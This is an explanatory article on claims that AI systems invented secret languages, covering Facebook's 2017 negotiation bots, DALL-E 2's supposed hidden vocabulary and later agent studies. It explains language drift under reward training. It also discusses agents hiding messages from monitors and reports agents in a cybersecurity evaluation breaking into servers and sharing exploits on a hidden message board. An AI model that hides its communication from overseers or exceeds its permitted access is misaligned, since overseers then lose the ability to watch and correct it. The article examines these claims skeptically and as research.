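# Claims that AI systems invented secret languages, read from gibberish outputs

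## What was claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

The best-known claims that an AI system had invented a secret language came from two short strings of text. In 2017, a negotiating chatbot at Facebook produced "balls have zero to me to me to me". In 2022, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" appeared in a picture made by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that generates images from written descriptions.

The Facebook line comes from a conversation between two bots, Alice and Bob, that had to divide a pool of books, hats and balls. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the research paper on the system, mentions a "divergence from human language" in passing. Facebook went further in its announcement, *Deal or no deal*, stating that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Adrienne LaFrance then printed the transcript in an article for The Atlantic, which Nextgov also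 ran as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017).

The bird word comes from a different source, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022). Daras and Dimakis asked DALL-E 2 for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. When they entered some of the garbled text from the picture as a new request, the program drew birds. They concluded that it seems to have a "hidden vocabulary" in which "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds. On a web page about the paper, they refer to "the DALLE-2 language".

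The idea has outlasted both systems. It returned in February 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post, appeared to call for private channels. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compared coverage of the bots with the 2017 headlines. The idea returned again in September, when Euronews reported on a study of agents in virtual worlds under the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

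### How the systems read and write text

Both systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically by running the network on examples or tasks and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result.

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, the units in which the model reads or writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. According to an explainer on DALL-E 2 in The Conversation, whole words lump together different senses of one spelling (a tennis match, a match for lighting a fire), while single characters carry little meaning. DALL-E 2 uses a compromise called byte-pair encoding, which builds a set of tokens by repeatedly merging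 the most frequent pairs of neighbouring pieces of text. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare or invented word is split into fragments, so "glimmerfish" might become "gl", "immer" and "fish".

The Facebook bots worked from a fixed list of words that had occurred in human conversations, and Lewis and colleagues replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a single marker for "unknown". The bots could therefore use English words in an odd order or in an odd way, but they could not coin new ones. DALL-E 2 draws the lettering in its pictures as shapes, with no list of permitted words. That lettering is turned into tokens only when someone types it back in as a prompt.

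Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The list had 256 entries for each word in a Facebook dialogue. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar settings, so "hat" will usually be closer to "cap" than to "Tuesday". Whole sentences and images can also have embeddings. The text a user gives a model is called the prompt. In DALL-E 2, a separate network, CLIP, turns the prompt into an embedding that guides the drawing. Even a nonsense prompt gets an embedding. DALL-E 2 has no way to reject a prompt as unintelligible, as The Conversation points out, so it always draws something. A picture drawn from a nonsense prompt is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the prompt had a meaning.

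How a network was trained also matters, because some kinds of training keep its text close to ordinary English and others do not. In training by imitation, the network predicts each token in text that people wrote from the tokens before it. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token the person wrote more probable, which pulls the network's output towards the way people write. Formally, it maximises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it. Suppose the text so far is "I would like the", and the network gives "hat" a probability of 0.3 and "ball" 0.1. If the person wrote "ball", the adjustment raises the 0.1 at the expense of the alternatives.

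Training by reward (reinforcement learning) gives the network no text to copy. The network writes something, the task returns a score, and the training procedure maximises the expected score by making the choices that led to good scores more probable. In Facebook's description, the reward for a deal was passed back to every word the bot had produced, so one successful conversation could reinforce useful and useless words alike. The score for a deal also doesn't depend on grammar. If nothing else keeps the text in English, it can drift away from English without lowering the score. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of experiments in which networks learn to communicate, treats this language drift as the main difficulty in combining the two kinds of training.

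### What a gibberish string can be

The most modest interpretation of a strange string is that it is noise. Suppose an image generator draws a street with a shop sign that reads "BRELT OSK", and on the next run the sign reads "MUNDIVA". Someone types "BRELT OSK" into the program and gets a bakery, then a bus, then a lake. If they had stopped after the bakery, they might have thought the sign was a word meaning bread. This kind of selection was a concern in 2022, when few people had access to DALL-E 2 and, as The Conversation warned, the pictures in circulation were ones somebody had picked from many. Benjamin Hilton, an analyst whose posts The Independent quoted, thought that much of the evidence looked like "stochastic, random noise".

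Patterns in a text are weak evidence of a message, because degenerate text also has patterns, and they need not express anything. A model that writes "the train leaves at nine at nine at nine at nine" has fallen into a loop. It predicts each token from the text so far, so each repetition can make another more likely. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), found the Facebook transcript strikingly similar to what Google Translate then produced when people fed it nonsense.

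Drifted English is text that began as ordinary English and changed as agents were trained to succeed at a task. "I want both hats and you can have the ball" might shrink over many rounds to "hat hat me ball you". Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* quotes a similar illustration from 2017 by Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, in which an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Drifted English can also look normal. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which the agents' sentences stayed fluent and grammatical, but nothing prevented "dogs" from referring to cats. The term describes only where a text came from, not whether it still carries information, so a drifted string may be degenerate or may belong to a working code.

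A learned association is a link between a piece of text and a concept that a model picked up from its training data. For example, starlings belong to the family Sturnidae, and Latin names like this appear in captions of bird photographs. An image generator might well respond to the invented word "sturnibax" with a starling because of the word's first few letters. This doesn't require two parties to agree on what the word means. The Batch's *Top 100 AI Startups, Inside the Mind of DALL·E 2* lists this kind of association among the proposed explanations for the DALL-E 2 words, along with an internal language and chance.

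Such an association requires a stable meaning, which noise lacks. If "sturnibax" stands for starlings, then "an oil painting of a sturnibax" should produce painted starlings, and "a sturnibax on a bicycle" should produce a starling on a bicycle, on most attempts. Hilton applied this standard to DALL-E 2, requiring the supposed words to work across prompts, including those that asked for a different style.

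An adversarial input meets a lower standard. It looks meaningless or harmless to people but pushes a model towards a particular output, and it needs to do so only in the setting that an attacker cares about. For example, somebody might try thousands of letter strings on a spam filter and discover that any advertisement ending in "zeq hollim" gets through. The string has no meaning, but it shifts the filter's internal numbers to values at which the filter sorts badly, and changing one letter may undo the effect. The Conversation reports a real example, "zoning tapping fiennes", which reliably set off racist or otherwise harmful output in some language models. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that their prompts are adversarial examples for CLIP, with the embedding of the nonsense word close to that of "bird". That conjecture does not exclude a learned association, since a fragment that the model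 links with birds could put the embedding there.

None of these readings involves communication, which a shared code requires. In a shared code, one agent uses a mapping from signals to meanings to send messages, and another uses it to interpret them. Suppose one program inspects parcels and a second, which cannot see them, sorts them into bins. The first sends "kk" for fragile and "kz" for heavy. If an experimenter changes "kk" to "kz" on the way and the parcel lands in the bin for heavy goods, the second program is using the signal. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a laboratory version in which a sender network gets two photographs, one marked as the target, and emits one symbol. A receiver network gets the symbol and both photographs and has to pick the target. Both networks earn a reward when it picks correctly, and nobody assigns meanings to the symbols beforehand.

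Communication also requires a receiver whose behaviour depends on the signal. Text that faithfully reflects what the sender observed communicates nothing if the receiver ignores it. Success at the joint task does not prove that the agents communicated through the text. Lazaridou and Baroni cite agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what they wrote in those turns.

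A language is more than a list of signals. In the parcel example, say "mo" means the top shelf and "du" the bottom shelf. If the second program has received "kk mo" and "kz du" but never "kk du", and it puts the fragile parcel on the bottom shelf the first time it receives "kk du", the parts appear to combine. This property is called compositionality: the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are joined. Languages can have it to different degrees. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni review, agents instructed each other by combining symbols for an action, an agent and a landmark, and the order of the symbols made no difference. In English, word order can change the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

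Researchers often apply an even stricter standard. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), an experiment with agents that forage together in a grid world, tests for four hallmarks of natural language besides compositionality. Signals need not resemble what they stand for (arbitrariness), and the same agent can both send and receive them (interchangeability). They can refer to things out of sight (displacement), and newcomers can learn them from existing users (cultural transmission). Everyday usage is much looser. Liberman noted that people speak of "machine language" and call Python a computer language, and he was willing to call the Facebook bots' system a language in that sense. But he doubted that it had the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language. Some of the disagreement over such cases is about what "language" means.

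Present systems can meet even the strictest requirements. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) paired two language-model agents in a fictional emergency. One agent could see a sick alien's symptoms, and the other had the list of remedies. The pairing of symptoms with remedies changed every round, and each character of a message used up time. When agents had a tight time budget and a chance to confer between rounds, those running on the stronger models replaced English with compressed codes. In one run, according to the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand*, one agent shortened a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the other acted on it correctly. The agents could also write and interpret combinations that had not come up before, and newcomers learned the code by watching others use it.

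### Whether a code is secret

"Secret" adds a claim about purpose. A pharmacist's shorthand is unreadable to most customers, but it is meant to save time, not to hide anything from them. To show intent to conceal, one would need evidence that the obscurity depends on who is watching, such as agents that write plain English when nobody is reading and switch to code when a monitor is present. The alien rescue provided no such evidence, since the agents had nobody to hide their messages from. They were also not instructed to encode them. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the GlossoGen team's own summary, attributes the shorter messages to time pressure.

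A hidden channel is also different from unreadable text. According to Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. They exchanged exploits on a hidden message board and developed a shorthand there. The board would have hidden full English sentences just as well, and the shorthand may have served only to keep messages brief.

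The two claims are easily confused, as the study behind the Euronews headline shows. The New York company Emergence placed groups of ten agents in eight virtual worlds, then had other language models judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the gist of the agents' messages. These models rated 40 per cent of messages as unintelligible in the world that ran on Google's Gemini and 30 per cent in the one that ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, the company cautions in its report that shared jargon does not by itself indicate deliberate concealment. Yet Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) reports that Emergence's executive chairman, Satya Nitta, spoke of clear evidence that the agents try to be less transparent than expected.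 A count of unreadable messages, however high, cannot support Nitta's statement.

A bot's written wish for privacy is not sufficient evidence by itself either. The Moltbook agents run on language models that learned mostly from human text, including a lot of science fiction about plotting machines and many forum posts by people asking to continue in private. Kahn thinks the posts about encrypted channels probably imitate such material. A researcher who looked into three viral screenshots linked two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

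## How the Facebook negotiation bots were trained and why their English broke down

Like the agents on Moltbook, the Facebook bots were first trained to imitate human text. They learned to continue negotiations between people, and at this stage they wrote readable English. The English broke down in the second stage, when the researchers rewarded good deals and trained both bots in a conversation at the same time. Lewis and colleagues reported the problem in June 2017, in the paper that introduced the bots, and described two measures they had taken against it.

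### The game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each of them. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

The players take turns writing messages until one marks the negotiation as finished. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the two entries match, each player scores the value of the items received, and if they conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may also walk away without a deal, which also gives both zero.

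One negotiation in the paper, between a person and a bot, had a pool of three books, three hats and one ball. Each book was worth 2 points to the person and 1 to the bot, each hat was worth 1 to the person and 2 to the bot, and the ball was worth 1 to both. Both began by asking for the books and the hats. The person ended up with the three books and scored 3 × 2 = 6, while the bot took the hats and the ball and scored 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The messages affect the score only through what each side enters at the end, so both would have scored zero if the person had entered "three books and the ball" by mistake.

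### Learning from human negotiations

Lewis and colleagues first had people play the game with each other on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They collected 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80 per cent ended in a deal.

Each dialogue gave two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example began with six numbers, the count and value of each kind of item. The dialogue's text followed, with markers separating the messages that player wrote from those they read. The example ended with the final division of the items, also written as six numbers.

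The bot was a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It learned to predict each token from the earlier ones and from the player's items and values. Another part of the network learned to predict the final division from the finished dialogue. Training minimised the sum of two penalties:

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g) − 0.5 · Σ log p(oⱼ | x, g)

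Here g is the player's items and values, x is the whole dialogue, and oⱼ is one of the numbers in the final division. The first penalty is the imitation objective given earlier with its sign reversed, and the second applies the same idea to the deals people entered.

When the resulting bot negotiated with a copy of itself, 76 per cent of its messages were exact copies of messages in the human data. The researchers read the rest and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English sentences when taken one at a time. But the bot bargained badly, giving in too easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides for Stanford, Lewis explains that the model only tries to imitate human actions, without any understanding of the task. In one of his examples, one side says it will take everything and the other accepts.

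### Training by reward

The researchers used self-play to make the bots bargain harder. In self-play, a model practises against a copy or near-copy of itself. Two bots, A and B, started from the imitation model and held a complete negotiation. The training procedure then adjusted A's weights according to A's score.

The adjustment follows REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. Every token that A wrote receives a credit, which depends on how the deal compares with A's usual results and on how close the token was to the end of the conversation. For a single token, the credit is

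R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is A's score for the deal, μ is the running average of A's earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the position of the token. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a token loses 5 per cent of its credit for each step that separates it from the end.

Suppose a training conversation ends with the deal described above, worth 7 points to A, whose average so far is 5. The last token gets a credit of 7 − 5 = 2, and a token ten places earlier gets 0.95¹⁰ × 2, or about 1.2. If the two final entries had conflicted, A would have scored 0, so the last token would have received 0 − 5 = −5 and the one ten places earlier about −3.

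The procedure changes the weights in the direction

Σ R(xₜ) · ∇ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g)

where the sum runs over A's own tokens and ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the logarithm fastest. Tokens with positive credit become more probable and tokens with negative credit less probable. Imitation uses almost the same expression, but with human text in place of the bot's own text and a credit of 1 for every token.

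A useless word can become more likely if the conversation it appears in ends in a good deal. Suppose that at the end of a message the network gives "hats" a probability of 0.5, "books" 0.3 and "me" 0.2, and picks "me", which makes no sense there. The conversation still ends in a good deal, so the word gets a credit of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that training directly adjusts the scores from which the network computes these probabilities, with a step size of 0.1. The probability of "me" then rises to about 0.24, and that of "hats" drops to 0.47. If the deal had failed and the credit had been −5, the probability of "me" would have fallen to about 0.12.

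### Why the wording was free to change

The credit formula uses only the score and the word's position, not whether the English is correct. In the long run, a word with no influence on the deal should gain about as much credit from good conversations as it loses in bad ones. But the researchers used only 4,086 simulated conversations, too few for the gains and losses to cancel exactly, and with imitation switched off, nothing corrects the difference.

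The network's design made this worse because the same weights determined both what the bot proposed and how it phrased the proposal. If holding out for the hats led to better deals, REINFORCE changed the weights to make such demands more likely, and that change could also disturb the word order of an unrelated sentence. Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, identify this entanglement of strategy and language as a reason reward training can damage a bot's English.

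It also matters whether B keeps changing. If B stays as it was after the imitation stage, it has learned how people respond to English, so A needs to stay fairly close to English to get predictable answers. If B also changes, it can adapt to A's altered wording, and odd wording need not hurt A's results. A can then move further from English, and B can follow. When Lewis and colleagues let both bots change, they saw the divergence from human language that their paper mentions in passing. They did not run an experiment to separate the causes, so the evidence for the partner's role comes mainly from later work with other games.

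### The exchange in Lewis's slides

Lewis shows an example of the divergence. The first bot opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The second answers "balls have zero to me" and then writes "to me" eight more times. The first bot's next message is "you i everything else" with more full stops, and the second replies "balls have a ball to me", again repeating "to me". A third round is much the same, except that the second bot's message breaks off mid-repetition, after "to". The first bot then writes only "i" and full stops.

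In the slides, the exchange comes after the two basic steps of the method, self-play and reward, and before the measures for keeping the language human-like, so it probably comes from a run without those measures. All the words are English because the bots worked from a fixed list. Some ordinary bargaining is still recognisable. People playing this game do offer each other "everything else", and "balls have zero to me" looks like a garbled version of a remark that the balls have zero value to the speaker.

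The training could plausibly explain the repetition too. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) rewarded a translation program only for the success of a second program that used its output, and it also began repeating the same token. They note that their program had no explicit incentive to produce the token that ends a message. The Facebook bots also received no reward for stopping promptly. Lewis and colleagues also doubled the network's scores before drawing each word, which squares the odds between any two words. A continuation twice as probable as its rival became four times as probable, which would make a loop harder to leave once it had started.

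None of this shows whether the second bot could get any information from the full stops, or whether the first could get any from the number of times "to me" appeared. Finding out would require testing how each bot responded to changes in the other's messages.

### The two safeguards and their effect

The first safeguard was to train only bot A on the conversations and keep bot B fixed as the imitation model. The second was to make one supervised update after every four reward updates, training the network again to predict what people had written. Facebook said in its announcement that this extra training was meant to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language.

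Both safeguards were part of the published method. The June 2017 paper describes the fixed partner in its account of reward training and cites the observed divergence as the reason for it. The fixed partner can't have been a reaction to the news stories about a secret language, because those stories drew on this paper and the announcement.

To see how far the reward-trained bot had moved from human language, the researchers measured its perplexity on human dialogues that they had kept out of training. Perplexity is

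exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁, g))

where N is the number of tokens. A model that always hesitated between five equally likely words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 5. The imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reward-trained model 5.86. Put differently, the typical probability that the model gave to the next human word (the geometric mean) fell from about 18 per cent to about 17 per cent.

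That change is small and does not necessarily mean worse English. Lewis and colleagues note that a model may also predict people less well because it has learned to make different decisions, such as refusing an offer that most people would accept. Their other measure shows no loss. Each model ranked 2,083 human messages by how likely they were at a given point in a dialogue, and the message the person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitation model and 518th for the reward-trained one. However, the paper reports no perplexity for a run in which both bots changed, so the results show that the protected bot stayed close to human language but not how much each safeguard contributed. The check on new sentences covered only the imitation model.

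The reward improved the bargaining, at least against the imitation model used as the training partner. In those negotiations, the reward-trained bot scored 7.1 on average and its opponent 4.2. Against people, it scored 4.3 to their 5.0, and 67 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77 per cent for the imitation model. The reward-trained bots tended to rephrase the same demand each turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. In one conversation from Lewis's slides, a person asks the bot whether it is reading what they write, and the bot keeps repeating that it will take the balls and the hat.

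Some bots also began to misuse ordinary English words. One version combined reward training with a search in which the bot simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages, then sent the most promising one. This bot sometimes started a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern in the human data, where such words usually came at the end of a negotiation and the partner rarely objected afterwards. Yarats and Lewis later saw the same behaviour only in bots that used the search. A measure of fluency would not detect this problem, because the words were still English even though the bot no longer used them to mean what people mean by them.

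### Separating what to say from how to say it

In their 2018 paper, Yarats and Lewis changed the network so that reward training could no longer affect the wording. The new bot first chooses an intent, a code for what the next message should achieve. A separate part of the network then turns the code into a sentence.

The model had to learn the codes because nobody had labelled the human messages. For each pool of items, it sorted messages into 50 groups based on how well a group predicted the rest of the dialogue, including the final deal, rather than on the words in the messages. As a result, quite different sentences could end up in the same group. When the pool was two books, one hat and two balls, one group contained two messages that proposed the same deal but shared few words: a request for the hat and one book, and an offer to give up one book and both balls but not the hat.

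Yarats and Lewis then compared three kinds of reward training. In the first, REINFORCE could change all the weights. The second added supervised updates on human text, much as in 2017. In the third, REINFORCE could change only the weights that choose the intent, leaving the part that writes the sentences unchanged. Changing all the weights produced high rewards but poor language. Changing only the intent weights also raised the reward substantially, and the language stayed close to human language.

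The bots repeated themselves less when reward training was applied to the intent alone. Only 1 per cent of dialogues then contained the same message more than once, compared with 12 per cent when reward training was applied to all the weights and combined with supervised updates. This suggests that the supervised updates in 2017 had reduced the damage to the bots' English without removing its cause.

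Human ratings give weaker support. Yarats and Lewis collected 1,415 dialogues in which people negotiated with a bot or another person and then rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. Reward training lowered the new bot's rating from 3.68 to 3.60, and that of a carefully tuned word-by-word bot from 3.56 to 3.52. Human partners received 3.85. The new bot scored slightly higher both with and without reward training, but the training lowered both bots' ratings only slightly, so we can't conclude from them that the separation protected the English.

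The paper also offers an explanation for the gibberish. In self-play, a bot can earn a high reward by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that the baseline model never encountered in training. Imitation teaches a bot to respond to the kinds of messages people send, and a string such as "to me to me to me" is very different from those. The bot still has to respond, and its response to some strings may happen to be a generous deal. Such a string then works like an adversarial input, and the two bots don't need to share an understanding of it. This could happen even with a fixed partner, which may be why the researchers didn't rely on that alone.

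### How later experiments measured the drift

Language drift is hard to study in the negotiation game because there is no single correct message to compare with what a bot wrote. Lee and colleagues therefore built a translation game, citing the Facebook result as an example of drift. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. Both had already learned to translate. During reward training, the first agent's reward rose with the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The researchers also had correct English translations, so they could measure how far the first agent's English had drifted. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for the overlap between a translation and a reference translation.

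| Training in the game | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint on the English | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for probable English and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With no constraint, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. Letting the second agent adapt to the first produced about three quarters of that gain without any drift. One drifted message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and ended with repeated "table", but the second agent still produced a German sentence about an older man. In one run, the first agent came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference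 translation contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. So agents that start from English can give an English word a new meaning, and in this game the meaning could be identified because the correct answer was known.

The two constraints addressed different faults. Rewarding probable English made the messages more fluent, but a fluent message can still be about the wrong thing. The researchers therefore also rewarded messages for how well they matched a photograph of the scene. Both changes improved the German as well as the English, so in this game, making the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task.

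*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one. It divides drift into three kinds. In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical. In semantic drift, the text no longer fits what it is supposed to describe, as when an agent writes "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the trained listener interprets a message differently than a person would.

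When the researchers trained an image-captioning model for reward without limiting its language, it described a picture with "it is camping camping" and more repetitions of "camping". The listener that had trained with it chose correctly 82 per cent of the time on difficult pairs, but people did so only 62 per cent of the time. People had scored 78 per cent with the same kind of model before reward training. The best result came from a method similar in spirit to that of Yarats and Lewis. The researchers froze the captioning model, let it propose 20 captions and used the reward only to learn which one to send. People chose correctly 86 per cent of the time with these captions.

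Pragmatic drift was possible even when every message was a caption written by a person. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right one, presumably because the two networks had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the pictures. The gap between the trained listener and people grew as the researchers let reward training change more parts of the networks.

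The same study comes closest to testing Facebook's use of a fixed partner. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People then understood three of the four better. The speaker most like the Facebook bots was a pretrained model whose weights could change during reward training, with a penalty for departing from its original language. It improved from 69 to 75 per cent. The fourth speaker got slightly worse, falling from 71 to 68 per cent. A fixed partner seems to help, but it doesn't keep the language intact by itself.

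In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) examined the other safeguard, mixing reward training with supervised training on human text. They used the French–English–German game and varied the weight of the supervised part. With a low weight, the German was good but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift, but the German scored up to 3.6 BLEU points lower than with the method they proposed. In that method, a copy of the agent trains for reward briefly and then produces examples, which the original agent learns to imitate before the cycle repeats. Imitation tends to pass on the regular parts of the language and lose the irregular ones. The agent's English stayed about as good as at the start, while its German improved by 12.6 points. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with reward training only, the English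 deteriorated quickly, so the protection had to continue for as long as the reward training did.

A recent mathematical treatment helps explain why. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ]

Here P is the distribution of human text and answers for a prompt x, E is the average over prompts and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model gives lower probability to what people would write. They prove that if a model writes some text and then an answer, and earns a reward only when the answer is correct, training places no upper limit on the drift, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. The proof concerns a single model rather than a pair of negotiators, but the situation is similar because the Facebook reward also depended only on what came after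 the text. It shows that drift can continue indefinitely while the reward keeps rising, not that it must do so in any particular run. Neither proof covers Facebook's mixture of four reward updates to one supervised update, which lies between the two cases.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model could achieve. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose agents did better with constraints on their English. The theorem is about the best possible model, while Lee and colleagues compared models that training found, and a constraint can steer a limited search towards better solutions. Their definition of drift also counts the answer as part of the language. If people give several answers to a question and a model's probability of giving one of them approaches 100%, its measured drift grows without limit, even if every sentence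 it writes is plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a good negotiator has to become unreadable.

### The same game with newer models

The Facebook network learned English from a few thousand short negotiations. Later language models were trained on vast amounts of text before playing the game, and their results have been different. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, play the game of dividing books, hats and balls. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the dialogues with above-average scores. Both sides therefore changed from round to round, unlike in Facebook's final method.

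Under the original rules, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. The improvement against people would hardly have been possible if the messages had become unreadable. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often rather than from better bargaining. The dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary smaller, but the language remained usable even without human negotiations to keep it stable.

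Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt to itself, or that better language models may be more resistant to the harmful effects of self-play. The training method is another possible reason. The model imitated only its own earlier, complete dialogues that had gone well, and a dialogue that became repetitive would seldom have been among them. REINFORCE, by contrast, adjusts the probability of every word after every game. The experiment therefore can't show that a large model would stay readable under the 2017 procedure.

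In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which players discuss who among them is an impostor. They rewarded messages that moved other players' beliefs towards the truth and penalized departures from the original model's language. When the penalty was too weak, the models stopped using natural language within a few rounds of training and produced random tokens, and some sent only line breaks. When the penalty was strong enough, the models accused suspects and gave evidence in English, and they won twice as often as models with standard reward training.

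Newer negotiation studies have not repeated the 2017 comparison directly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses hats, books and balls, but the players in that game submit proposals without talking, so there are no messages in which language could drift. Its game with free conversation uses only coins. Training on the outcome of a negotiation can produce persuasive language as well as broken English. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion weights, rewarded for the economic value of its deals, progressed from naive bargaining to what the paper calls "sophisticated linguistic persuasion" and obtained more than twice the reward of much larger models.

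## How the bots' broken English was reported as a secret language

Lewis and colleagues wrote in their paper that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", not that the bots had invented a language. The phrase "invent new languages" does appear in the paper, but it refers to two other studies, one of which Batra co-wrote.

Facebook itself made the stronger claim. In its announcement, it repeated the sentence about divergence and added "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". A language for negotiating has to work between two parties, whereas text can diverge from English without meaning anything to anyone. The paper contains no test of whether the bots understood each other. The journalists who wrote that the bots had made up a language got that claim from the company that ran the experiment.

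### June 2017: a "non-human language"

Sneha's *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (2017), a timeline of the coverage for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, dates Facebook's announcement to June 14 and the paper to June 16. LaFrance had already written her first article for The Atlantic by June 16, when Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted it. She had noticed the added words, which she called a "buried line" in Facebook's report, and concluded that the bots were communicating in "their own non-human language".

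The term "non-human" was LaFrance's. The researchers had described a departure from human language, and the bots still used English words because they had no others. LaFrance was enthusiastic rather than fearful, and she told readers who felt no wonder at the news to watch *Blade Runner*.

Other outlets went a little further. On June 19, 2017, The Next Web described "an entirely new language" in *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language*, but admitted that it was "mostly gibberish". In *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language*, the World Economic Forum guessed that this was the researchers' most "baffling and thrilling" discovery. Lewis later told the fact-checking site Snopes that the discovery was "not important or particularly surprising".

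LaFrance's second article, published on June 20, included the transcript. In the version Nextgov ran, she compared the bots to twins who make up a "secret language, understandable only to them", and added that many linguists doubt such twins are saying anything specific. The researchers did not describe the bots' text as secret in any of their statements from that summer.

In the same article, a Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like the one in the transcript sometimes still ended in a successful deal, which the paper doesn't mention. This is the best evidence from 2017 that the bots were communicating, but it is weak. The article doesn't give a success rate, and a deal only requires the two final entries to match. Bots that had trained together might have fallen into fixed habits, with one of them always claiming the balls, and their entries would then match regardless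 of what they wrote to each other.

Liberman, whom LaFrance interviewed, wrote on Language Log that the system was "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident" and predicted that it would have no descendants within a few years.

### July 14: Fast Company and "Then they stopped it"

A month later, Mark Wilson returned to the story in Co.Design, the design section of Fast Company, under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Wilson had interviewed Batra and Lewis, and most later reports took their quotations from his article.

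According to the extract in Snopes, Wilson wrote that the researchers had "made a mistake in programming". Batra made a narrower claim, that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". This is accurate, since the reward depended only on the deal. The paper doesn't mention a programming error. The researchers had tried one way of training the bots, disliked the result and tried another.

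Wilson also introduced the transcript as a discussion between what might be the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet. This mixed up two versions of the system. Bots trained with the two safeguards produced the good negotiating results, but the transcript probably came from a run without them. He also called the method a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique in which one part imitates real data, such as photographs, and another tries to tell the imitations from the originals.

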